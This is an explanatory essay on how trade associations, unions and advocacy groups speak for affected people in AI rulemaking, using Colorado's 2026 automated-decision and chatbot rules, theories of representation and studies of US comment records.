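# Who speaks for affected people when AI rules are written: trade associations, unions and advocacy groups

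## How do organisations take part in writing AI rules?

Before governments settle the text of a rule, law or policy on artificial intelligence (AI), they usually hold a consultation, which is a formal invitation to comment on the plan. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, almost anyone may respond, but most of the detailed responses come from organisations. These include trade associations, which companies fund to act for them jointly, as well as unions, professional bodies, consumer groups and civil-liberties groups. Many write on behalf of people who take no part themselves. For example, a business federation may speak for shopkeepers, and a charity for young children. The rules settle practical matters, such as whether an employer must tell a rejected applicant that software scored the application, or whether a chatbot operator must estimate a user's age.

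How far a comment can carry depends partly on the procedure, because officials owe more to commenters under some procedures than under others.

### The main openings

In the United States, federal agencies turn broad statutes into specific rules, mostly through notice and comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence set out in the Administrative Procedure Act: an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments in writing or at hearings, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Anyone may comment. Most agencies post the proposal and the comments on regulations.gov, where each proposal has its own public file, or docket. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, but the agency may reject every comment if it gives adequate reasons.

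An agency issues a request for information earlier, before any rule exists. It asks open questions and may use the answers for guidance, a report or a later proposal, or may not use them. Comments are not always published. When Tran and colleagues assembled the comments on 40 federal AI dockets, a mix of proposed rules and requests for information, they had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that the public could not see.

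British ministries work under looser rules. No general statute sets out when a department must consult, but once it does consult, the courts expect it to do so fairly. Under the standard named after the 1985 case *Gunning*, the department must consult while its proposals can still change, give enough information and time for a proper answer, and weigh the answers conscientiously. Under government guidance, departments should also publish a response, normally within twelve weeks of the closing date. This is often a summary with the government's conclusions. Departments do not always publish the individual replies, which makes it harder for outsiders to check who wrote and on whose behalf.

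The European Commission is the main drafter of EU laws, and the EU treaties oblige it to consult widely. It now begins most major proposals with a call for evidence, a short online paper that sets out the problem and the options, usually with four weeks for replies. For larger initiatives it adds a questionnaire that stays open for about twelve weeks. The Commission posts the replies, with names withheld on request, and publishes a summary, but it does not have to reply to each respondent. The EU's AI Act went through an older version of this process. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, studied the consultation that ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the law. Companies, associations, NGOs, universities, public bodies and private citizens could fill in an online form with fixed questions and space for free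 text. The researchers point out that outside groups can also take part through closed consultations, hearings in the European Parliament and informal lobbying.

Legislative hearings are the most selective way for organisations to take part. US congressional committees choose their witnesses and publish the written statements and usually a recording, but they do not have to reply to the witnesses. House rules require witnesses who appear for private organisations to disclose certain federal grants and foreign-government payments, but not their funding in general. Select committees of the UK House of Commons accept written evidence from anyone but choose whom to question in person, and the government normally responds to the committee's report within two months. Some US state legislatures, including Colorado's, let any member of the public sign up to testify on a bill.

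### A worked case: Colorado in 2026

Colorado shows how these stages fit together. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems but never put it into practice. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189). Under the new act, as described in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an organisation must give notice if it lets software "materially influence" a decision about someone's job, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation must explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. A second law, the Chatbot Safety Act (HB 26-1263), requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, tell users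 they are talking to a machine, and keep protocols for suicide and self-harm.

Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature left much of the detail to the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had to adopt rules on the explanations and the human review by that date.

His office, the Department of Law, began with an informal round of public comment from 15 June to 13 July. The department's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) asked, for instance, what would make a human review "meaningful" and how to tell companionship from the emotional dependence that the chatbot law restricts. Anyone could reply, and the office posted the replies online. These early comments had little legal weight. The web page that collected them, the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026),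 said only that they "may be added" to the official record, whereas comments in the formal round enter it automatically. Experienced participants adjusted their comments accordingly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a national business federation, called its July submission "intentionally directional" and reserved the right to say more once a draft existed.

The formal round began with the draft on 11 August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the Act, software materially influences a decision only if its output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" factor. Under the first reading, an output falls outside the law only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it falls outside if it was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when other evidence played a significantly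 larger role. If a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and also glances at an AI score, the first reading would probably bring that score under the law, and the second might not.

The notice set two deadlines for comments. Those that arrived by 4 September could shape a revised draft, and the record stayed open until the hearing on 26 October. An organisation that met the first deadline could therefore read the revision and write again. Anyone could also request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposal's publication in the state register. Few people who do not follow rulemaking for a living would have known in time.

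In the September round, business groups asked mainly for more time and narrower duties. They included the Chamber and SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, banks and asset managers. The department had planned to circulate its revision by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October, which left commenters twenty days before the hearing. In the draft, the department adopted the second, narrower reading of "materially influence", which the Chamber had recommended, but kept the January start. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber, credited the department with "a number of constructive revisions", but objected that officials had met the request for a delay only with a cover letter saying they would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw argued that such a statement is not binding.

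The hearing opened at ten on a Monday morning, in Denver and by video. Department staff were to present the draft and the comments so far, then call on speakers in the room, those online, and anyone else who raised a hand. Online speakers had to register a name and an email address. They could also name an organisation they represented, but the notice included no request for evidence that the organisation had authorised them or had anyone's support. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for changes that day, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. On the other side, a lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. Individuals also took part, including Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas.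 Her comment on what a rejected person needs to contest a decision was filed two days earlier and published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*.

The Colorado Attorney General's office promised on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page to consider every written comment it received by the close of the hearing. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and that they were still not final on 3 December. Under the adopted text, if a hiring manager sees an applicant's AI score before or while deciding, the state presumes that the score mattered unless the employer produces evidence that it did not. An employer must also confirm a request for human review within ten days and finish the review within 45.

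The Act's start date is still 1 January 2027, but enforcement does not begin then. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, attributes the delay to a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed in April against the earlier law. Staney writes that a court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the Act until two weeks after the judge rules.

### The kinds of organisation

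Tran and colleagues sort commenters into six classes: individuals, businesses, trade groups and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities and governments. These classes are enough to count who comments, but they show less about whether a group can speak for anyone else, because civil society organisations are funded and governed in very different ways. The table divides organisations by who funds them, who controls them and whom they say they speak for. It describes the usual pattern, and individual organisations depart from it.

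| Kind of organisation | Who pays | Who decides its positions | Whom it names as beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Member companies, often with higher dues for larger firms | A board and committees of member companies, with paid staff | Its industry, and often consumers or small firms as well |
| Union | Workers, through dues | Elected officers and delegates, sometimes a ballot of members | Its members, and often all workers in the field |
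| Professional or creators' body | Practitioners, through subscriptions or a share of the royalties it collects | A council or board, usually elected | The whole profession, including people who never joined |
| Membership NGO | Members, donors and grant-makers | A board, which members may or may not elect | Consumers, parents, patients or another broad group |
| NGO without members | Foundations, individual donors, sometimes companies | Staff and a board that usually chooses its own successors | Users, children or the public |
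| Front group | A sponsor that it does not plainly name | The sponsor | Ordinary citizens, consumers or small businesses |

Trade associations in the Colorado record were open about having members with a stake. NetChoice (2026) told the attorney general that its member companies "build, deploy, and integrate" the technologies the two laws cover. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) said it represented "a broad cross-section" of technology and communications firms. Crenshaw wrote that the Chamber represents the interests of more than three million businesses, as well as local chambers and industry associations. In such a federation, a shop may belong to a town chamber that belongs to the national one, which puts the shop's owner two steps away from whoever approves a letter on AI.

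Advocacy groups vary at least as much. EPIC, which calls itself a public interest research center, filed jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The Consumer Federation's members are consumer organisations rather than individual shoppers. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) also commented as a non-profit, and its funders include companies as well as foundations. A group's non-profit status therefore doesn't show who funds it or who makes its decisions.

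Organisations' motives partly reflect their financial interests. Tallberg and colleagues assume that business associations protect their members' commercial interests, unions protect wages and job security, and NGOs act on principle, though often tactically. The 505 submissions they studied from the 2020 EU consultation roughly fit this assumption. Companies and their associations worried less about AI and favoured lighter rules than other respondents did, but every type of respondent supported some form of regulation.

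A front group differs from all of these because it hides who is behind it. Trade associations also run on company money, but they say so. In the 1990s the National Smokers Alliance presented itself as a movement of ordinary American smokers, but a public relations firm had set it up with money from the tobacco company Philip Morris. An official who read its letters without knowing this would have mistaken a manufacturer's position for that of its customers.

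### Why officials rely on such groups

Officials need knowledge they do not have. For example, the Colorado department asked when a developer would not know what data had trained its own system, a question only people who build or buy such systems can answer. An association can collect that experience from many firms and remove trade secrets before writing to officials. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But in their own results on AI, business commenters cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of equal length. Counting citations misses some kinds of expertise, however, such as a bank's account of how its loan software works.

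A second reason is the volume of comments, which reached 13,698 across the 40 federal dockets. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 of them as too short to hold much substance, and individuals had written 8,327 of those. A single letter from an association or coalition replaces many separate ones. The members have usually argued out their differences before sending it, so the official saves time but doesn't see what they disagreed about.

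Some affected people will never submit comments. To answer the Colorado notice in full, a person had to compare two legal standards with nine factors between them and give up part of a working day to speak at the hearing. Many of those with the most at stake had no reason to try, because until the Act takes effect, a tenant or job applicant turned down by a scoring tool may not know that a tool was involved.

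## What entitles an organisation to speak for other people?

Unlike a legislator, a charity that writes to an attorney general about hiring software cannot point to an election, and the job applicants it names may never have asked it to write. Some organisations can show a mandate, which is evidence that the people they name approved the position, such as a ballot or a vote of delegates. Others rely on expertise, shared experience or a record of good work. Political theorists disagree about how far any of these entitles a group to speak for others.

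### Authorisation and accountability

Most discussions begin with *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several meanings of "representation" that people often confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts them into four views. On the formal view, representation depends on authorisation (how the representative got the position) and accountability (whether the people represented can punish or remove the representative). On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people represented. On the symbolic view, those people should accept the representative as standing for them. On the substantive view, the representative should advance policies that serve them.

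An organisation can do well on one view and badly on another. Suppose delivery drivers elect their union's leaders every three years, but none of the leaders has driven since delivery companies began using AI to set pay. The union has formal authorisation but little descriptive likeness to the drivers. A charity run by five current drivers has that likeness, but no other driver chose it to speak for them.

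Pitkin gave limited weight to formal arrangements. An election shows that someone holds the position legitimately, and the threat of losing the next one may keep them attentive, but neither shows whether they act well between elections. She defined representation as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them.

Accountability doesn't have to involve the threat of removal. According to the encyclopedia, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as punishment from accountability as giving an account, in which representatives explain what they did and why. Mansbridge argues that choosing a representative who already wants what the represented want is more efficient than policing one who doesn't. A donor who joins a privacy group because she trusts its director is making that kind of choice. The argument is weaker for people who never chose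 the group.

### The representative claim

In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objected that Pitkin concentrated on the representative and took the represented as given. He argued that, in practice, speakers first describe a constituency and then present themselves as the right people to speak for it. He divided such a representative claim into five parts. A maker presents an audience with a subject that stands for an object, and the object relates to a referent.

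In the Colorado rulemaking, for example, the maker was Crenshaw and the subject was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The object was the shared interest of the businesses the Chamber says it represents, and the audience was the attorney general's office. The referent was the actual firms, including any that disagreed with the Chamber or had never bought hiring software.

Saward compares a spokesperson's depiction of a constituency to a portrait, which is distinct from the person it shows. On this account, spokespeople attribute interests to a constituency more than they discover them there. Two sincere groups can therefore describe the same people differently, with one presenting parents as frightened of chatbots and the other presenting them as grateful for chatbots' help with homework.

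The people described can dispute the description by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?", which Saward calls reading back. A claim to speak for people can also silence them, because officials who have heard from a spokesperson may see no need to hear from anyone else. Sometimes, though, people who hear themselves described as a group begin to act as one, if only to object. Saward gives an example of a failed claim from the 2005 British general election, when the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration and the vote did not bear this out. Voters could respond to Howard at the polls, but in a consultation the claim is made to an official, and the people named may never learn that anyone spoke for them.

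The 2006 article explains how claims work but leaves open which ones deserve acceptance. A reply, *Representation as claims-making* (2010), argued that this focus on performance risked neglecting Pitkin's requirement that representatives be responsive to the people they represent. Saward's *Making Representations* later proposed that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Meeting either standard requires evidence from outside the letter, such as signs that the people named saw the position and accepted it, or that the group changed its position when they objected.

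### Who organises, and why members pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why some constituencies have an organisation while others with as much at stake have none. He starts from the fact that a favourable rule is a public good for everyone it favours. Once it exists, nobody can withhold its benefit from those who did not help to win it, so each beneficiary does best by leaving the others to contribute.

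Suppose a change to a draft rule would save an industry $1 million, and the campaign for it would cost $200,000. If one firm has 40% of the market and gains in proportion, it saves $400,000 and will pay for the whole campaign. If 10,000 equal firms share the saving, each gains $100 and none can make a noticeable difference alone. The campaign may then never start, even if all 10,000 want it. Olson called the first case the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the smaller firms benefit without paying their share. But a firm that pays for a campaign is well placed to decide the campaign's demands.

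Olson's figures from American business in the mid-twentieth century fit this account. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members, but about 5% of them contributed about half the money, and fewer than 1% had held 63% of the directorships. Business as a whole is a large group with the usual difficulty in organising. Olson thought that single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes, while the national federations lost on broader questions such as social welfare.

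Large groups that do organise usually compel people to join, as some unions do, or offer something only members can have. The American Farm Bureau Federation grew because farmers who joined their county bureau got priority help from an agricultural adviser paid partly by the government. It had 466,000 members in 1921. Then an agreement restricted the work advisers could do for the bureaus, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, although in the 1920s the federation had been winning laws that farmers liked. Olson concluded that farmers had been paying for the advice, and that the lobbying was a by-product. Falling farm incomes probably also explain part of the drop.

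The political scientist Robert Salisbury turned this reasoning into a theory of exchange in 1969. He treats the organiser as an entrepreneur who invests in a package of benefits and offers it to members in return for dues. Some benefits are material, such as insurance or legal advice, some are social, and some are expressive, meaning the satisfaction of backing a cause. The group lasts as long as members think the package is worth the dues and the organiser earns enough to continue. The organiser can use any surplus to lobby for positions that members have never considered.

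Sabatier, in *Interest Group Membership and Organization*, notes that Salisbury followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main reason people join, whereas most later scholars give more weight to political beliefs. An official who knows only that an association has ten thousand members therefore cannot tell whether they joined because they share its politics or because they wanted a benefit such as insurance.

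### From constituent to submission

The owner of a small bakery in Pueblo, Colorado, who uses software to sort job applications is a constituent of any group that claims to speak for small employers. If she joins her town's chamber of commerce, perhaps to meet customers, she becomes a member. The chamber belongs to a larger federation, whose governing body approves a general position, for instance that AI rules should not burden small employers. Staff then write a submission to officials, deciding which reading of "de minimis" to support and how long a delay to request. The submission refers to businesses like hers, but nobody was required to ask for her views.

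Members often want this. The baker pays dues partly so that she doesn't have to compare legal standards herself. The timetable also limits how much anyone can ask her, since the weeks between Colorado's interim draft and the hearing were hardly enough for a national federation to poll local chambers and for those chambers to poll their members.

Divergence is a gap between a group's stated position and what its constituency wants or would benefit from. It can arise in four places: between members who disagree, between leaders and members, between members and the wider constituency, and between funders and the people the group says it speaks for.

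### Disagreement between members

Suppose an association has ten member companies. Two large firms each pay 35% of the dues, and eight small firms split the remaining 30% equally. The government proposes a rule on AI and invites comments. All eight small firms want an exemption, but the two large firms don't, perhaps because it would lower their smaller competitors' costs. The association's comment will depend on whether it gives each firm one vote or weights votes by dues.

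| Voting rule | Result | What the association tells officials |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per member | 8 to 2 in favour | It supports the exemption |
| Votes weighted by dues | 70 to 30 against | It opposes the exemption |
| Unanimity | No agreed position | Nothing about the exemption |

The ten firms hold the same opinions in every row. The association's silence is especially easy for an official to misread. Under the unanimity rule, the association may write at length about twenty points on which all ten firms agree. The official may then assume that small firms don't particularly need an exemption, since their own association never mentioned one.

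Each voting rule has a reasonable defence. One vote per member treats the firms as equals. Weighting by dues gives more say to the members who pay the most, and who may also have the most at stake. Unanimity prevents the association from spending a member's money on a campaign against that member. Olson observed that factions within an organisation normally share some interest, or they would not keep the organisation going. An association that speaks only where its members agree protects that shared interest.

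The dues can affect the outcome even when they don't count as votes. If one large firm resigns over the exemption, the association loses 35% of its income, more than the 30% it would lose if all eight small firms resigned. A director with salaries to pay therefore has a reason to soften the letter after an 8 to 2 vote, or to keep the exemption off the agenda.

### Leaders and members

Even when an organisation's members agree, the people who run it may come to want something different from the members. The sociologist Robert Michels studied this in the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged, and in the labour movement around it. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, describes how Italian farm workers' leagues at first kept their leaders under tight control. A leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office. A representative needed written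 authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Members could inspect the accounts at any time.

Michels argued that such controls do not last as an organisation grows. Ten thousand members cannot meet to discuss every decision, and negotiations begin to require legal knowledge and practice in public speaking. The organisation therefore hires full-time officials. They refer difficult matters to committees that meet in private, and the members receive summary reports. This can happen without any dishonesty, because officials gain experience that members lack and get used to deciding things on their own.

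Party and union officials also have a personal stake in keeping their posts. From 1906 the German Social Democratic Party ran a school in Berlin that trained workers for posts in the party and the unions. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 40 had to go back to manual work afterwards, and Michels reports that people who had to do so tended to resent the party.

Robert Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." That claim is too strong for his evidence, which came mainly from socialist parties and unions of one period. He also allowed that the labour movement produced people who questioned their leaders, and that education would help members check those leaders. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts a weaker version, that large parties at least tend to come under the control of their professional staff. One exception to Michels's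 rule was the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union whose two internal parties regularly replaced each other in office for much of the twentieth century.

Researchers can measure the tendency of leaders to diverge from their members, and have done so for unions by comparing leaders' positions with members' opinions. Such divergence can easily arise in consultations on AI, because few members will have read the draft rule, while the staff member who has read it knows which demands officials are likely to grant. She may drop a demand that members care about because she thinks officials will refuse it. Members might agree if she explained her reasons, but they might also have preferred to make the demand publicly and lose.

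### Members and the wider constituency

A group can follow its active members faithfully and still neglect other people it claims to speak for. The American political scientist Dara Strolovitch tested this on organisations whose purpose is to speak for disadvantaged people, including women's groups, civil rights groups, unions and anti-poverty groups. *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006) combined a survey of 286 national organisations with in-depth interviews at forty.

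Strolovitch asked organisations how active they were on issues that affected different parts of their constituencies. For women's groups, these issues included violence against women, which could affect any woman; affirmative action in higher education, which mattered most to relatively advantaged women; and welfare policy, which mattered most to poor women. Across the survey, organisations were substantially less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups than on those affecting advantaged ones. Leaders tended to describe the concerns of the better-off as common to everyone and those of the worse-off as narrow, although both affected only part of the constituency.

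The survey relied on officers' own accounts of their work, and officers had little reason to understate what they did for their poorest constituents, so the true gap may be wider. However, the data date from 2000 and measure effort on an issue rather than whether the group took the position its constituents wanted. In her summary for the Scholars Strategy Network (2012), Strolovitch describes the biases as unintentional and not universal, and recommends that groups bring people from the most disadvantaged subgroups onto their staff and boards.

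A rule on AI can divide a constituency in the same way. A disability organisation might press for better automatic captions, which many of its active members use every day, and put less effort into questions about software that screens benefit claims. That software could matter more to disabled people who are too poor or too ill to attend the organisation's meetings.

### Funders and the people named

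Strolovitch credits advocacy groups with what she calls compensatory representation, in which they speak for people whom elections leave under-represented. But she adds in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power* that national groups need substantial money to do this. Their poorest constituents can seldom provide it, so it comes from other sources.

Whoever funds an advocacy group gains a form of control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven kinds of accountability that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for international organisations. One is fiscal, meaning that a funder can restrict or withdraw the budget. In a charity without members, the people it speaks for have no comparable power, because they cannot vote out the board or withhold dues. A foundation that covers the whole budget also removes the difficulty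 Olson described of getting thousands of people to contribute, so the group can survive without persuading any of the people it speaks for.

Funders can influence what organisations work on without dictating it. If one foundation pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI and a technology company pays for work on innovation, staff will write proposals on those subjects. A tenant with a complaint about a scoring tool may find that no organisation has a budget for it. Groups can therefore leave some subjects out even if every letter they send is sincere.

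Funding alone, however, does not prove that a group's position differs from that of the people it claims to speak for. Funders look for groups that already agree with them, and a position that suits a funder may also suit those people. To show a difference, a critic has to compare the group's position with evidence about the people themselves. Outsiders can trace the money only where disclosure rules or the group's own reports reveal it.

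### Preferences and interests

That comparison can use two kinds of evidence, which often support different conclusions. Surveys and ballots record people's preferences, meaning what they say they want. Evidence of their interests, meaning what would benefit them, comes from consequences such as wages, prices, injuries and mistaken decisions.

Suppose a poll finds that most job applicants would give up the right to an explanation in return for a faster decision. The poll is good evidence of what they prefer, but whether the exchange would benefit them depends on facts it did not measure, such as how often an explanation reveals a false record that cost someone the job. If a trial then found that explanations reveal many such errors, it would not show that applicants want explanations, since someone with rent due on Friday may need a quick answer more than a correct one. People also support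 measures for reasons other than their own benefit. For example, an illustrator with a secure salary may back strict licensing of training data out of loyalty to freelancers.

Theorists have long argued over whether a representative should be a delegate, who carries out constituents' wishes, or a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, is the best-known defender of the trustee. As Pitkin explains, Burke regarded interests as objective, few in number and "unattached" to particular people. In his view, the agricultural interest was not simply whatever farmers wanted. A group that speaks for "innovation" or "creativity" today reasons in much the same way.

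Pitkin wanted representatives to attend to both interests and wishes, but did not fully explain how anyone could identify an objective interest. Saward doubted that a representative can ever simply find a constituency's interests, because someone always has to interpret them. How hard it is to identify interests depends on the subject. Hardly anyone disputes that a false criminal record harms a job applicant, but how much privacy a worker should trade for safety at work is a question of values that no study of consequences can settle.

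A group may still be serving its constituents when it contradicts a poll of them, if it understands the consequences better than the people polled. But this defence is easy to make and could excuse almost any position. It is more credible when the group publishes its evidence about the consequences and admits that its constituents currently disagree.

### Speaking without a mandate

Some people cannot give a mandate. A six-year-old cannot approve a position on age checks for chatbots. An association of job applicants would lose members as they found work. Workers without a union may have no body that could hold a ballot. Olson ended his book with such "forgotten groups", among them migrant farm labourers, who shared urgent interests but had no lobby. If officials listened only to organisations with a mandate, they would hear less about these people and more from associations of a dozen large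 companies, which can easily agree a position.

Burke offered a justification that does not depend on consent. In his time Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Bristol did, and both depended on trade, so Burke held that Bristol's members represented Birmingham "virtually". The argument holds only as far as the interests match. Burke denied that it covered the American colonists or Irish Catholics, because no elected member shared their situation.

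The same limit applies to unions and parents. A warehouse workers' union can reasonably speak for non-members about monitoring software, because the same system watches everyone in the building. If the union asks employers to hire its members first, it no longer shares the non-members' interest. Parents care about most of their children's interests, but a teenager who wants to ask a chatbot a private question may have an interest in keeping the conversation from them.

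The main objection is that people who cannot authorise a speaker usually cannot correct one either. Saward quotes the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote of a "usurpatory ventriloquism" in which spokespeople put their own words into the mouths of a group. Children are especially exposed to this because people can defend almost any restriction or product by saying it is for children's good.

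A group can reduce the problem of speaking for others by limiting its claims to what it has evidence for. Evidence of harm is enough to support a claim that something harms people, but to say what people want, the group needs evidence that someone asked them. For example, a paediatricians' association might write that a chatbot's late-night notifications disrupt children's sleep, and an official can check the studies. If the association writes that parents want the notifications banned, the official needs to know which parents it asked.

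## What do comment records and hearing testimony reveal?

An official can seldom tell from an association's letter which parents it asked. Comparing letters reveals more, and agencies publish thousands of them. Researchers have used these records to count who comments on AI policy, what evidence they cite and which subjects they raise. Checking whether an association's position matches those of its members requires comparing them one provision at a time.

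### Evidence in comments to US agencies

Tran and colleagues chose their 40 federal dockets from 208 search results, keeping those strongly related to AI that had led to some official response, such as guidance or a report. They then cut the 13,698 comments to 2,664, mostly by removing those under two pages, which came largely from individuals.

A person writing in her own name often has one thing to report, such as losing a regular client to an image generator, and can do so in a paragraph. An association has staff who answer the agency's questions in order and add footnotes. A two-page minimum therefore comes close to selecting only commenters with such staff. It suits a study of citations, because one-paragraph comments seldom contain any, but it excludes most of the people organisations say they write for.

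The researchers also removed exact and near-duplicate comments, which often come from organised campaigns. In one pair they reproduce, two self-described everyday Americans, an animation artist and a small business owner with clients in the entertainment industry, object in nearly identical words to the copyright exceptions that AI companies want. A template response, a comment copied or adapted from text that an organisation distributed, gives an agency few new facts about AI. But it is evidence that the signer saw and endorsed a position, while most long letters contain no evidence that the people they mention did so.

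*DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US rules, cites the legal scholar Nina Mendelson's argument that agencies should take individuals' comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. Its figures help explain why agencies find this hard. Industry comments concentrate on economic costs and benefits (63%), law firms' on legal questions (67%) and unions' on safety (39%), while individuals' comments are spread across many subjects. An agency can answer a concentrated objection once but has to work through scattered ones separately.

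Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in each remaining comment, after checking the model's work against 101 documents they had annotated themselves. They compared kinds of commenter with a regression that holds length constant, because doubling a comment's length goes with about 2.4 times as many citations. The regression produces a rate ratio, which is the number of sources expected from one kind of commenter divided by the number expected from a business, for comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cites about 4.0 sources. The ratio for trade associations and coalitions is 1.67, so a comment of that length from one of them would cite about 6.7.

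| Commenter | Rate ratio, all sources | Expected sources, typical length | Rate ratio, legal sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 | 3.33 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 | 2.84 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 | 2.20 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 | 1.19 |

The totals for trade groups, governments, civil society and universities are too close to rank statistically. Trade groups cite legal sources at 3.33 times the business rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 5.36, while the rates for governments and universities do not differ reliably from the business rate. The trade groups' ratio is still a multiple of a small number, because businesses hardly cite law. The study's figures imply that business comments cite about one legal source for every seventeen websites, and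 trade groups' comments about one for every nine.

Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms draw on informal sources and their associations supply the legal and official material. The mix of sources fits this idea. Associations cite government documents at 2.29 times the rate of firms, but they do not reliably cite more research articles. Of the 748 research works that firms cited, 117 were their own, compared with 7 of the 443 that associations cited. This pattern would be expected if companies shared a legal team but did their research in-house.

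Other explanations are possible. The researchers did not match associations to their members, so the firms in the sample may belong to different associations or to none. Civil society organisations also cite law at more than twice the rate of businesses, which suggests that lawyers and policy staff write this way whoever employs them. Some organisations may also be misclassified, since the software that sorted them by industry was right in 84 of 100 test cases, although the researchers kept only its higher-confidence results. Establishing a division of labour would require comparing an association's comment with those of its own members.

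The study's title refers to the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who argue for one policy, and honest brokers, who widen the range of choices. Tran and colleagues see civil society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cite more of every kind of source. But the researchers did not record what any comment recommended, and a group can cite many sources in support of a single demand, or cite mainly its own work. Just 38 of 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and of those 38, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

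### Ten thousand responses to one request

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for information that ran from 6 February to 15 March. The official record, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, was posted by NITRD, a federal research office, and contains 10,068 responses. Officials removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request before publishing it, so the record does not show how many people signed the same letter.

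About 755 responses, or 7.5% of the total, came from companies, non-profits, academics, professional bodies and state or local governments, according to a count by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. When Australia consulted on AI, individuals sent 161 responses, or 36%, and firms sent 106, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025). That study found large differences between three countries in who responded, and linked them to outreach, the design of each consultation and local concerns. A high share of responses from individuals may therefore show only that a campaign or a news story reached them before the deadline.

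Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort all 10,068 responses by type of author and outlook on AI. They counted 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology firms and venture capital investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Their civil society category covers everyone outside the technology industry, as well as every trade association. It includes a freelance illustrator, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, so the 9,318 figure does not separate ordinary people from organised business.

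Much of the study's detail comes instead from 45 responses that the researchers selected and read closely. Companies in this group generally wanted light regulation and American leadership, while universities, advocacy groups and think tanks gave more weight to fairness, accountability and ways for harmed people to seek redress. None of the 45 responses came from an individual. Individuals' views are clearer in a set of 463 responses in which the software could find only one outlook instead of two. Many of these described training AI on creative work as theft, and some called for a halt to AI development.

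The discarded responses also matter. One writer called AI a scam and said it had "no place in the future of America." Carvão and colleagues excluded the comment because it offered nothing that officials could act on. That is a fair reason in a study of policy proposals, but the comment still clearly states what one citizen wants.

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025, a month after Carvão and colleagues published. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with the responses through topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The researchers concluded that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and reflects individuals' concerns less.

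Topic modelling detects shared subjects but not shared opinions, so it would find the same topic in a letter asking for more data centres and one asking for a ban on them. The IAPP's analysts instead read the 755 organisational responses for content and compared them with the plan.

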